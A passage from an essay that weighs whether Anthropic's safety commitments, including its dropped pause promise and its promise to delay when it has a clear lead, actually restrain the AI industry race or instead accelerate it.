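Sceptics can reply that rivals copied the procedures in Anthropic's policy but not its most demanding part, the promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Anthropic itself later dropped that promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he thinks admitting this openly was better than silently breaking them later.

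A careful leader can also speed up the race, even if it is sincere. It has to build models as good as its rivals' to influence those companies, and each of these models gives them a reason to hurry. For example, Anthropic's success in coding contributed to OpenAI missing sales targets in 2026. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, adding a company also makes the race more dangerous.

Anthropic answers that the race would continue without it, with less careful companies in front. Its researchers and investors might also have gone to those companies if Anthropic did not exist, so its effect on the overall speed of the race could be small. But any company can make this argument, and if every provider believes it is more responsible than the rest, none of them will slow down.

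Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead is a partial reply to the charge that it is only looking for an excuse to race, because such a company would have no reason to make the promise. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a clear lead, and in a close race the promise may never apply.

So far, rivals seem to copy a leader's safety measures more readily when they would lose few sales by doing so. OpenAI, for example, has not copied Anthropic's promise to keep its assistant free of ads, and doing so now would mean giving up a fast-growing ad business.
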